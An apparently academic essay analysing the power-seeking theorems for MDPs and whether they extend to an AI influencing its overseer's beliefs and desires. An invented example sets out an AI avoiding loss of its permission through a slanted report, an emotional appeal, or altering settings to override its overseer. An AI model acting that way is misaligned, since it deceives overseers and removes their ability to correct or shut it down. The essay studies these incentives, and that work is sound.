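# Power-Seeking Theorems and the Control of Human Preferences

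## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will find many of the same intermediate steps useful. For example, a machine for curing malaria and a machine for counting grains of sand each do better if nobody switches them off. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless-looking goals would still tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard form. He argued that some things raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this combines two claims, that such things are useful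 to many agents and that many agents will pursue them. Money is useful to nearly everyone, but that doesn't mean nearly everyone will rob a bank to get it.

Turner, Smith and colleagues turned part of these verbal arguments into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at NeurIPS in 2021). They proved that in certain environments most goals make it optimal to keep options open, which often includes staying switched on. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that the agent need not be optimal. The results bear on whether an advanced AI would resist its overseers, the people who can correct, retrain or shut it down. An AI might resist physically, but it might also change what its overseers want or believe. Whether the theorems cover that case depends on what they state and assume.

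### States, policies and rewards

The theorems are about Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. In the video game Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and runs from ghosts, the state is everything on the screen and an action is a push of the joystick.

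A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number, and it stands for the agent's goal. The agent collects the number for each state it visits, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the rewards that come later. At $\gamma = 1/2$, a reward one step away counts for half and a reward two steps away for a quarter. The value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the total it can expect to collect:

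$$V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\right].$$

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is its value.

Turner and colleagues start from an MDP with no reward function and look at what the agent can do there. Each policy has a visit distribution, written $\mathbf f^{\pi,s}$, which lists how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value for a given goal is the sum, over all states, of the discounted visits times the reward. The agent's options are therefore a set of vectors, and its goal is a separate vector of rewards. In their proofs, Turner and colleagues keep the options fixed while shuffling which states get which rewards.

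In the paper's running example (with state names simplified here), the agent begins at a start state with three actions. One shuts it down by moving it to a terminal state $\varnothing$ that it can never leave. Going left takes it through a doorway into a room with two states, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. Going right takes it through another doorway into a room with states $r_1$ and $r_2$. The agent can't leave either room. On the right, it can stay in either state or move between them. On the left, it can stay in $\ell_1$ or move to $\ell_2$, but from $\ell_2$ it must return to $\ell_1$ on the next step. There is one distinct visit distribution for shutdown, four for going left and six for going right.

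### POWER

The everyday word "power" covers a lot. Turner and colleagues take one philosophical account of it, the ability to achieve a range of goals, and make it a number. They write it in capitals to keep it apart from the ordinary notion:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

The expression inside the average is the best the agent could do from state $s$ for a reward function drawn from some distribution $\mathcal D$, minus the reward for $s$ itself, which the agent can't control because it is already there. This difference is averaged over all the goals that $\mathcal D$ could have produced. The fraction in front converts the total into roughly a per-step figure, which keeps it from growing without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

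Now suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In the terminal state the agent receives the same reward forever, so its POWER is the average of one draw, which is 1/2. In $r_1$ the agent can stay put or move to $r_2$ and stay there, whichever gives the higher reward, so its POWER is the average of the better of two draws, which is 2/3. The POWER of $\ell_1$ is in between, at $\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$. This is close to 2/3 for a very short-sighted agent and falls towards 7/12 for a patient one, because if $\ell_2$ has the higher reward, the agent can only be there every other step. The maximum possible POWER is the average of the highest reward in the environment, and a state has this maximum if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there.

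An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. This definition only compares actions, so it doesn't classify an action as power-seeking on its own. It also doesn't refer to other people or to dominance over them.

An obvious weakness is that POWER depends on $\mathcal D$, and the choice of $\mathcal D$ can produce any ranking. If $\mathcal D$ puts all its weight on a goal that rewards only being in $\varnothing$, the shutdown state has the highest POWER in the environment. The same problem affects which actions are optimal. Someone who wants to show that agents "tend" to avoid shutdown can pick a distribution of goals that gives that answer, and a sceptic can pick one that doesn't.

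### What "most goals" means

A goal's orbit is the set of reward functions produced by swapping which states get which rewards, in every possible way. A claim holds for "most goals" if it holds for most of the reward functions in every orbit.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a cut-down Pac-Man that can end in three ways. Going left, Pac-Man dies to a ghost. Going right, he survives and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. Start with a utility function that gives death 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. Its orbit has six members:

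| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Two of the six goals make death the best outcome, and four make survival the best. Any three different numbers would give the same split as 10, 5 and 0, because the highest number can go to any of three outcomes, two of which require staying alive. For the same reason, it doesn't matter that the starting goal was a strange one in which Pac-Man should die.

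The formal version covers distributions over goals as well as single goals. For two quantities $f_1$ and $f_2$ that depend on the distribution $\mathcal D$, Turner and colleagues write $f_1(\mathcal D)\ge_{\text{most}}f_2(\mathcal D)$ when, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy $f_1>f_2$ as satisfy $f_1<f_2$. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", because the condition can hold when the two counts are equal or when $f_1=f_2$ for nearly every member of an orbit.

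The count also weights every member of an orbit equally. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others.

### Keeping options open

The first main result, Proposition 6.9, compares two actions available in the same state. Call them $a$ and $a'$, and let $F_a$ and $F_{a'}$ be the sets of visit distributions open to the agent after each. Suppose $F_a$ contains a copy of $F_{a'}$. This means that some relabelling $\phi$, which swaps certain states in pairs and leaves the others alone, turns every distribution in $F_{a'}$ into one that is already in $F_a$:

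$$\phi\cdot F_{a'}\subseteq F_a .$$

Two conclusions follow, each with a side condition. If the agent cannot get back to $s$ after taking $a'$, then $a$ seeks at least as much POWER as $a'$ for most distributions over goals. And if $a$ and $a'$ are the only ways from $s$ into the territory that lies beyond them, then $a$ is optimal at least as often as $a'$:

$$\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(s,a,\gamma)\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(s,a',\gamma)\qquad\text{for every }\gamma\in[0,1].$$

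Here $\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(s,a,\gamma)$ is the probability, over goals drawn from $\mathcal D$, that some optimal policy takes $a$ in $s$. For a single known goal, it is 1 or 0. When $a$ also allows a plan outside the copy that would be uniquely best for some goal, the reverse inequality fails for every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, so the tendency is one-sided.

The proof relies on a swap that nearly everything later in the theory reuses. In the running example, let $\phi$ swap the left doorway with the right doorway, $\ell_1$ with $r_1$, and $\ell_2$ with $r_2$. Take any goal $R$ for which going left is strictly best, and swap the rewards of these states to get a new goal. The right-hand counterpart of the best left-hand plan earns under the new goal what that plan earned under $R$. Every left-hand plan now earns what its right-hand counterpart earned under $R$, which was less than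 the best left-hand plan earned. Shutdown keeps its old reward, which was also less. So going right is strictly best under the new goal.

Doing the same swap twice restores the original goal, so two different left-favouring goals can never become the same right-favouring one. Each left-favouring goal in the orbit therefore has its own right-favouring partner, which means at least as many goals favour right as favour left. The side condition about territory rules out reaching the swapped states through the third option. Otherwise, the swap would change that option's value, and a left-favouring goal might not become a right-favouring one.

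Pairing in the other direction can fail, and these failures produce the lean. For example, a goal that is not in the paper gives reward 1 for $r_2$, 0.8 for $\ell_1$ and nothing elsewhere, with $\gamma=0.9$. The agent goes right and stays in $r_2$. After the swap, $\ell_2$ is worth 1 and $r_1$ is worth 0.8, but the agent cannot stay in $\ell_2$. Repeatedly leaving $\ell_2$ and returning yields a total discounted reward of about 4.3, compared with about 6.5 for staying in $r_1$. Going right is optimal for both goals, so this pair adds two to the count for right and none to the count for left.

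The proposition compares options two at a time, so it does not establish that the whole ranking holds for most goals. For most goals right beats left, and for most goals left beats shutdown in POWER, but these need not be the same goals.

It also gives no ranking when neither set of options contains a copy of the other, which is common. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the related point, in a different decision-theoretic framework, that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so instrumental convergence doesn't help predict what the agent will do. The paper argues that such results predict more where an agent has a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

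### Where patient agents end up

Turner and colleagues call the symmetries behind Proposition 6.9 hard to satisfy, because the match has to be exact at every time step, including in states the agent only passes through. Their second main result relaxes this requirement because it concerns only the long run.

At $\gamma=1$ an optimal agent maximizes its average reward per step over an endless future, so any finite number of steps makes no difference. Only the long-run share of time it spends in each state matters. A recurrent state distribution (RSD) is the set of these shares, formally the limit of $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)$ as $\gamma$ goes to 1. From the start state of the running example there are six RSDs: all the time in $\varnothing$, $\ell_1$, $r_1$ or $r_2$, an even split between two states on the left, and an even split between $r_1$ and $r_2$. The even split between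 $r_1$ and $r_2$ is never the unique best, since the agent could do at least as well by staying in whichever of the two has the higher reward.

Theorem 6.13 takes two sets of these long-run outcomes, $D$ and $D'$. Suppose $D$ contains a relabelled copy of $D'$, and suppose the remaining outcomes that could ever be uniquely best share no states with either set. Then

$$\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(D,\text{average})\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(D',\text{average}),$$

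where each side is the probability that an outcome in that set gives the highest average reward. In words, patient optimal agents tend to end up in the larger set of long-run outcomes. The proof is the same swap, applied to resting places instead of whole journeys. Since routes no longer have to match, the theorem applies to many environments that Proposition 6.9 cannot touch. Turner and colleagues mention a robot that can move about in three similar rooms, where the long-run outcomes fall into three matching groups, one per room.

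Corollary 6.14 is the special case that people usually have in mind when they say the theorems predict resistance to shutdown. Suppose the agent can reach and then remain for ever in state $x$, and can do the same in at least one other state. Then

$$\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(\mathrm{RSD}(s)\setminus\{\mathbf e_x\},\text{average})\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(\{\mathbf e_x\},\text{average}),$$

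where $\mathbf e_x$ stands for spending all one's time in $x$. For most goals, then, some outcome other than staying in $x$ does at least as well. If there is a third such state, the reverse inequality fails. The proof takes one line: swap the reward of $x$ with the reward of the other state.

The corollary also applies to states unrelated to shutdown, such as a robot idling in the exact centre of a room, where it could remain forever. Most goals do not have the robot stay there permanently, though it may cross the spot on its way somewhere else. Shutdown differs because it is terminal. An agent that enters it cannot leave, so an agent that is to end up elsewhere must never enter it. In Pac-Man, the immediate "game over" is one terminal state against thousands of other long-run outcomes, and most reward functions over the game's states make it optimal to dodge the nearest ghost, though hardly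 any of them resemble the game's real score.

Seeking POWER and acting optimally are different things, though they usually coincide in forks of this kind, where each branch leads to a separate set of outcomes. An appendix to the paper gives a small environment, with uniform rewards and $\gamma=1$, in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. Every long-run outcome worth reaching from the less powerful state can also be reached from the more powerful one, so the two sets of outcomes overlap and Theorem 6.13 does not apply. For most goals, going to the more powerful state is a detour. Showing that an action increases an agent's POWER therefore does not show that it is optimal for most goals.

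Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others in the environment. They present this as an extrapolation and say they do not yet formally understand when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower anyone else. Thorstad objects that the theorems give some support to the claim that an agent would avoid being shut down, but much less to the claim that it would go on to disempower humanity. The objection seems right about what the paper proves. To draw any conclusion about overseers, someone would have to write down an environment that includes them and check whether the theorems' conditions hold.

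### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli noticed that the swapping argument doesn't require the agent to maximise anything. It only requires the agent's choice to change when someone permutes the goal. So the theorems can't be set aside just because no trained system of any complexity is exactly optimal, though for a while that looked like the easiest reason to do so.

Let $\theta$ be whatever parameter steers a decision procedure. It might be a reward function, or it might be something cruder. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes, and let $f(B\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in $B$ when its parameter is $\theta$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if, for each orbit, one can find permutations $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ that do the following to every parameter $\theta^A$ in the orbit for which $A$ is likelier than $B$:

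1. each $\phi_i$ reverses the preference: once it has permuted the parameter, the procedure is likelier to pick from $B$ than from $A$;
2. each $\phi_i\cdot\theta^A$ is still a permitted parameter;
3. different permutations never produce the same result, even when they start from different $A$-favouring parameters.

Theorem 3.6 is the consequence. If $f$ is retargetable in $n$ ways, then in every orbit the parameters that favour $B$ outnumber those that favour $A$ by at least $n$ to one:

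$$\big|\{\theta': f(B\mid\theta')>f(A\mid\theta')\}\big|\;\ge\;n\,\big|\{\theta': f(B\mid\theta')<f(A\mid\theta')\}\big| .$$

The proof works by counting. Suppose $k$ members of the orbit favour $A$. The first condition lets each permutation turn these into $k$ members that favour $B$, the second keeps those members inside the set being counted, and the third stops the $n$ batches from overlapping. So at least $nk$ members favour $B$. In the Pac-Man table, $k$ is 2. Swapping death with the cherry gives two goals that favour survival, and swapping death with the apple gives the other two, for a total of four.

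The theorem quantifies how strong a tendency is, which the earlier work had left open. Ignoring ties, at least $n/(n+1)$ of each orbit favours $B$. The running example has four states in which an agent can remain for ever, one of which is shutdown. Three separate swaps are available, so at least three quarters of every orbit make avoiding shutdown optimal for a patient agent. The fraction rises as the agent has more places to end up. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die at once under the average-reward criterion.

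A large class of procedures qualifies, namely those whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided $B$ contains $n$ suitable copies of $A$ and the swaps leave the overall set of options unchanged. The class includes agents that sample a few plans and take the best, and "quantilizers", which pick at random from the top fraction of their options. It also includes some odd cases. An agent that minimises utility dies under two of the six Pac-Man goals and survives under four, as the maximiser does, though not the same four. A Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, survives with probability above 0.99 under four of the goals and below 0.01 under the other two.

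The satisficer picks at random among all outcomes worth at least some threshold, say 3. Under two of the six goals, only the cherry and the apple meet the threshold, so the agent certainly survives. Under the other four, death and one fruit meet it, so the agent is equally likely to die or survive. The theorem holds because survival is more likely than death under two goals and less likely under none. But averaged over the orbit, the agent still dies a third of the time, so an orbit-level tendency can exist even when the opposite behaviour is common.

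The theorem does not apply to procedures that are not retargetable. One example is a program that always picks death, because permuting its parameter does not change its choice. Weak learning algorithms can also fail to be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items in a series of deadly rooms. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never gets the key that opens the first room, so no reward for items elsewhere can make it leave. An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms, where there is a sword, may stay in the first room if the reward for a key exceeds the reward for a sword, but it leaves if the two rewards are exchanged. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. They speculate that better algorithms are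 more retargetable because they can find more outcomes.

The result also depends on what the parameter retargets. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose that climbing down is the only way to survive. A procedure that is retargetable over moves will, for most parameters, choose one of the other four and get the player killed. By the same counting argument, a procedure that is retargetable over later outcomes tends to keep the player alive. The theorems take as given whether the goal assigns values to moves or to outcomes.

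### What the theorems assume

Extending the results for MDPs to a new kind of environment no longer requires assuming optimality, but it still requires six other assumptions.

1. There are finitely many states. The results about MDPs need this throughout. Theorem 3.6 does not, but Turner and Tadepalli say they do not see how to apply it to partially observable processes with infinitely many states.
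2. The agent observes the state in full. A policy in an MDP takes the true state as its input, so the agent is never in doubt about where it is.
3. The dynamics are fixed. The probabilities that link actions to later states stay the same over time, and they also stay the same when the goal changes. The swap depends on this: it compares two agents with different goals in one and the same environment.
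4. The agent has a fixed goal, and the goal is defined over states. Rewards attach to the states themselves, with no regard to how the agent reached them, and nothing the agent does can alter the reward function.
5. The goals are closed under permutation. If a goal is in the count, so are its rearrangements, each with equal weight. Thorstad objects that a given agent maximises its own values and not permutations of them.
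6. One set of options contains a relabelled copy of the other. Turner and colleagues warn that irregular randomness in the environment can spoil the match, and a choice that the agent can later undo may fail the side conditions even when the match is perfect.

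## How can a person's desires and beliefs be part of the environment's state?

The theorems' assumptions don't restrict what a state may contain, so a modeller could include what an overseer wants and believes. Few formal models of people and AI systems do this. Most assume the AI's actions can't change the person's preferences, so researchers can't use them to study whether an AI would have reason to do so.

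### A second agent with its own goal

One option is to treat the person as another player. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022), a series of experiments at the company Gladstone AI, extends POWER to a human and an AI that share a gridworld, a small map where agents move from cell to cell. A state is a pair of positions, one for each agent. Each agent has a reward function over these pairs, and every reward is sampled from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The experimenters draw the two reward functions from a joint distribution, so they can make the goals identical, unrelated or anything in between.

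Training has two stages. The human first learns an optimal policy for its sampled goal while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze that policy and train the AI against it, on the grounds that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than a person that the person would seem to stand still. To the AI, the frozen human is part of the environment. Its moves help to determine the next state, much as the walls do. The human's POWER is

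$$\text{POWER}_H(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E\big[V^{\pi_H}_{R_H}(s,\gamma\mid \pi_A)-R_H(s)\big],$$

where $\pi_H$ is the frozen policy, $\pi_A$ is the policy the AI learned in response, and the average runs over sampled pairs of goals. It measures how well the human does with habits it formed before the AI could do anything purposeful. The AI's POWER has the same form with the roles exchanged, except that the AI's policy really is optimal in the world it faces.

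The main runs used a maze with 31 open cells and unrelated goals. Harris and Suo computed both agents' POWER in every state and correlated the two:

| | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted ($\gamma=0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted ($\gamma=0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four numbers are negative, so states that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though their goals were unrelated. In one short-sighted run, for example, the human's POWER at one cell was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction, where it had more moves. On a smaller 3×3 grid, the correlation in POWER rose to zero only when the correlation between the agents' rewards reached about 0.2. Agents with identical goals always collect the same reward at the same time, so their POWER is identical too.

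Forbidding the agents to share a cell had opposite effects at the two planning horizons. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, so they had a common interest in keeping apart. The far-sighted AI had its highest POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Signs of this option appeared rather abruptly as $\gamma$ rose above 0.9.

Harris and Suo call their evidence anecdotal. In early tests, they found that the AI's behaviour during the human's training affected the results fairly strongly. The correlations are also about POWER rather than which actions are optimal.

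The trapped human still wants what it wanted before. Its reward function was fixed before the AI started learning, and no action can alter it because a state contains only two positions. Rewards depend on pairs of positions, so each move by the AI changes which rewards the human can reach, but not the human's goal. The AI can't mislead the human either, because both agents always see the whole state.

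### A goal that the AI can learn but not alter

In an assistance game, the AI is supposed to serve the person's goal but doesn't know what it is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard definition. Chance picks an initial world state and a parameter $\theta$, which here stands for what the human wants. The human sees $\theta$ and the robot doesn't. At each step both act, and both receive the same reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. The next world state then follows from

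$$T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R).$$

The robot can learn about $\theta$ by watching the human, and the human has a reason to act in ways that teach it. In one example, the human values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, and the robot can make 90 of either or 50 of each. If $\theta=1/2$, the mixed batch is worth 50 and a batch of 90 paperclips is worth 45. If the robot could persuade the human to care only about paperclips, the 90 paperclips would be worth 90. The game doesn't allow this, because the transition rule $T$ changes only the world state, and $\theta$ keeps its randomly drawn value.

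Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any assistance game of this kind reduces to a problem for a single decision-maker who can't see the whole state. Each state in that problem pairs a world state with a value of $\theta$. The human's goal is then part of the state but still never changes, so $\theta$'s safety doesn't depend on its being outside the state.

Recent versions keep this feature. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled the game up to about $10^{400}$ possible goals, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) has the human and robot take turns, but in both the goal is fixed at the start. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let the human's preference vary from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't cause any of the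 changes.

They also show that learning can fail without that restriction. Suppose a human has three possible preferences but can send only two signals, and the pair scores a point whenever the assistant identifies the preference. In hindsight, a fixed code that gave up on the rarest preference would have scored in at least two thirds of the rounds. If nature can choose each preference in response to earlier play, it can hold the pair to an average of half a point per round, however they learn. The shortfall is at least $T/6$ points over $T$ rounds, so it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This is a worst case, and a person whose tastes shift with experience isn't trying to defeat the assistant. Still, the guarantees for learning depend on fixing the preferences in advance.

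Beliefs are easier for an AI to influence than desires. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) keeps $\theta$ static but lets the AI's actions affect what the human observes, so the AI can change what the human thinks is true but not what the human wants. An action is observation-interfering if it gives the human less information than another available action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. Even an assistant that fully shares the human's goal sometimes has to interfere, for example to pass on private information through what it lets the human see, or because the human makes more mistakes when given the full picture. A human who knows the AI's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that events to which the human gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but those beliefs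 will be less certain.

### Making the mental state changeable

In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005), Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define states that include descriptions of other agents, with their beliefs and preferences. They point out that the usual definition of a transition rule would let one agent's actions change any part of the state, including another agent's reward function. They exclude direct changes to other agents by assumption, because such manipulation "violates the notion of agents' autonomy". An agent's beliefs can change only when it observes something. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014), which develops algorithms for the same framework, keeps the assumption that actions directly change only the physical state.

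Autonomy is a good reason to object to manipulation, but it doesn't make manipulation impossible, and a model meant to detect an incentive to manipulate can't start by excluding it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, drop the restriction. Drawing on psychology and behavioural economics, they argue that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, including interaction with AI systems, and that some influence is therefore unavoidable. Writing $w$ for the world state, $d$ for desires and $b$ for beliefs (their letters differ), their transition rule is

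$$(w_{t+1},d_{t+1},b_{t+1})\sim P(\,\cdot\mid w_t,d_t,b_t,a_t,m_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the AI's action. The extra term $m_t$ is the structure of the interaction, such as how an interface frames the options. Designers and institutions control this structure. The person's mental state $(d,b)$ now appears on both sides of the rule, so the AI's action today can affect what the person wants and believes tomorrow.

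There is no term for the human's action. The person's behaviour is already inside the probabilities. One way to spell this out, which goes beyond Kanwal and Tran's single joint rule, is to suppose that the AI acts, the person's mind changes, the person makes a choice $h$, and the world then responds:

$$P(w',d',b'\mid w,d,b,a)=\sum_h M(d',b'\mid w,d,b,a)\;H(h\mid w,d',b')\;W(w'\mid w,a,h).$$

$M$ describes how the AI's action changes the mental state, $H$ how a person in that mental state chooses, and $W$ what the choice does to the world. Summing over all possible choices $h$ leaves an ordinary MDP transition rule.

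A person modeled as part of $P$ loses their strategy and only follows a response rule, so their decisions are mathematically no different from the weather. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered an earlier model that treats the human as part of the environment, but preferred one in which the human acts, since only an actor can have an incentive to teach. Turner ran into a similar difficulty in his work on side effects. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, he explained that his method's baseline did not distinguish between a human reacting to a robot and wind blowing through a door the robot had left open.

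Besides the formula, the power-seeking theorems for MDPs require a finite list of possible desires and beliefs, and the AI has to see which ones the person has. Kanwal and Tran instead treat both as hidden and have the AI infer them from behaviour and language. The interaction structure $m$ also has to stay the same, because the dynamics change if a designer changes the interface halfway through. Finally, $H$ can't depend on the AI's goal, because the swap works only if the person responds to the same action in the same way whatever that goal is.

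The AI's objective needs replacing too. In Kanwal and Tran's model, the AI tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within limits on its influence. An analysis of convergent incentives would instead consider every reward function in an orbit over the combined states $(w,d,b)$. Neither Kanwal and Tran's paper nor the theorems include this step, which comes from combining them.

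### An overseer reads a report

Suppose an AI's permission to operate runs out today unless its overseer renews it. The AI's last job went badly, but she hasn't heard about it yet. She wants to renew only systems that work, but she could become attached to the AI and want to keep it for its own sake.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose these (invented) numbers describe her. If she believes the job went well, she renews with probability 0.9. If she believes it went badly, she renews with probability 0.1 while she is careful and 0.6 if she has become attached. The AI has four possible actions:

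| AI's action | What it changes | Chance that permission continues |
|---|---|---|
| Send an accurate report | Beliefs, accurately | 0.10 |
| Send a slanted report, which she believes with probability 0.7 | Beliefs, often falsely | 0.66 |
| Send an accurate report with a warm personal appeal, which makes her attached with probability 0.4 | Beliefs, accurately, and sometimes desires | 0.30 |
| Send an accurate report and alter the settings so that permission continues whatever she decides | Beliefs, accurately, and what she can do | 1.00 |

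The slanted report gives $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$, with the second term covering the cases where she sees through it. The appeal gives $0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.1=0.30$. With the settings altered, she still refuses nine times out of ten, but refusing no longer has any effect.

Which action the AI will take depends on its reward function, so the table alone doesn't determine it. An AI with a reward for losing its permission might well send the accurate report. The model adds a record of how each outcome came about. The permission is in place after either a successful slant or a successful appeal, but the slant leaves a careful overseer with a false belief, while the appeal leaves an attached overseer who knows the truth. These are two different states of the MDP, so a reward function can give them different rewards.

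The accurate report also counts as influence, because she had no view about the job before reading it and has one afterwards. Influence includes both honest and dishonest ways of changing a mind, and the transition probabilities don't distinguish between them.

### Beliefs, desires and abilities

Telling the overseer the truth would undo the effect of the slanted report, but not that of the appeal. If someone shows the misled overseer what really happened, her chance of renewing goes back to 0.1. The attached overseer already knows what happened, so the same correction does nothing. Altering the settings requires no change in the overseer's mind, and is like the case of the maze AI that shuts the human in a corridor. In the AXRP interview, Turner similarly distinguished between being able to switch an agent off and not being manipulated out of wanting to. He thought his own method, which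 penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals, could help with the off switch in some settings. He expected it to do little about manipulation, except where manipulation was a way of gaining power.

Kanwal and Tran propose a separate safeguard for each effect. For desires, they limit how far the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy can differ from those under a reference policy, both in total and at any one step. For beliefs, they require that the expected error in factual beliefs that shape preferences doesn't grow. For abilities, they want the AI to favour policies that keep the person's options open when it is unsure what the person wants.

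They leave important details open. For instance, the limit on desires compares averages. If preferences are represented as a number on a scale, a policy that makes an overseer either devoted to the AI or hostile to it, with equal probability, could leave the average unchanged and so satisfy the limit.

In practice, a single message can change both beliefs and desires. Kanwal and Tran mention their earlier finding that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' preferences about education, and that correcting the theories changes those preferences. If desires respond to beliefs in this way, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's rule against direct manipulation offers less protection than it seems to, since an AI that can only show people things could still change what they want. But whether a change counts as a change in desires depends on what $d$ includes. A student who drops a study method after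 learning that it doesn't work may still have the same goal of learning the material. If $d$ includes only what people want for its own sake, only the student's beliefs have changed. If it also includes the means they favour, the student's desires have changed too.

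## Do most goals then favour control over what overseers want?

Applied literally, the theorems imply that most goals do favour control over what overseers want, provided that gaining influence over an overseer makes a greater number of lasting outcomes available than leaving her alone. Turner and colleagues don't work through a case that includes an overseer's mind, so the following example applies their theorem but is not one of their results.

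### One mental state against nine others

Suppose an AI has one chance to influence its overseer. If it leaves her alone, she settles permanently into a mental state $m_0$. If it takes the chance, it becomes the adviser she consults about everything, and on the next step it has to settle her permanently in one of nine other mental states, $m_1$ to $m_9$. The ten mental states differ in what she wants, but the world state is the same in all of them.

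Theorem 6.13 is about patient AIs, for which only the long run counts. There are ten long-run outcomes, one for each lasting mental state. Let $D'$ contain the outcome of leaving her alone, and let $D$ contain the nine outcomes of influence. The theorem requires $D$ to contain a relabelled copy of $D'$, and swapping $m_0$ with $m_1$ provides one. It also requires any remaining outcomes that could be uniquely best to share no states with the two sets, and here no outcomes remain. So

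$$\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(D,\text{average})\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(D',\text{average}).$$

Each of the other eight outcomes in $D$ is uniquely best for some goal, so the reverse inequality fails.

If a goal gives every state a different reward, nine in ten of the goals in its orbit favour influence, because the highest reward among the ten lasting mental states falls on each of them equally often. If a goal gives some states equal rewards, part of its orbit may be indifferent, but the rest still favours influence by at least nine to one. For example, a goal that rewards only one state has an orbit of twelve, because the starting state and the adviser's position are states too. Nine of the twelve favour influence and one favours leaving her alone. The other two reward a state that the AI only passes through, so a patient AI is indifferent. The ratio is higher for a goal that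 rewards two states equally, with 54 members of its orbit favouring influence, two favouring leaving her alone and ten indifferent.

If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of the nine outcomes of influence is worth 0.9 on average, and the single outcome of leaving her alone is worth 0.5. These averages are also the POWER of the two positions at $\gamma=1$. The 0.9 matches the share of goals that favour influence because the rewards are uniform. With rewards drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the averages would be about 2.83 and 1, but nine goals in ten would still favour influence.

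For a less patient AI, the step it spends as an adviser also matters. With uniform rewards, the probability that influence is optimal is $0.5+0.4\gamma$, which is 0.5 for an AI that looks only one step ahead and 0.86 at $\gamma=0.9$. Proposition 6.9, which covers every discount rate, doesn't apply because the plans that use influence pass through an extra state, and the plan of leaving her alone has no matching state.

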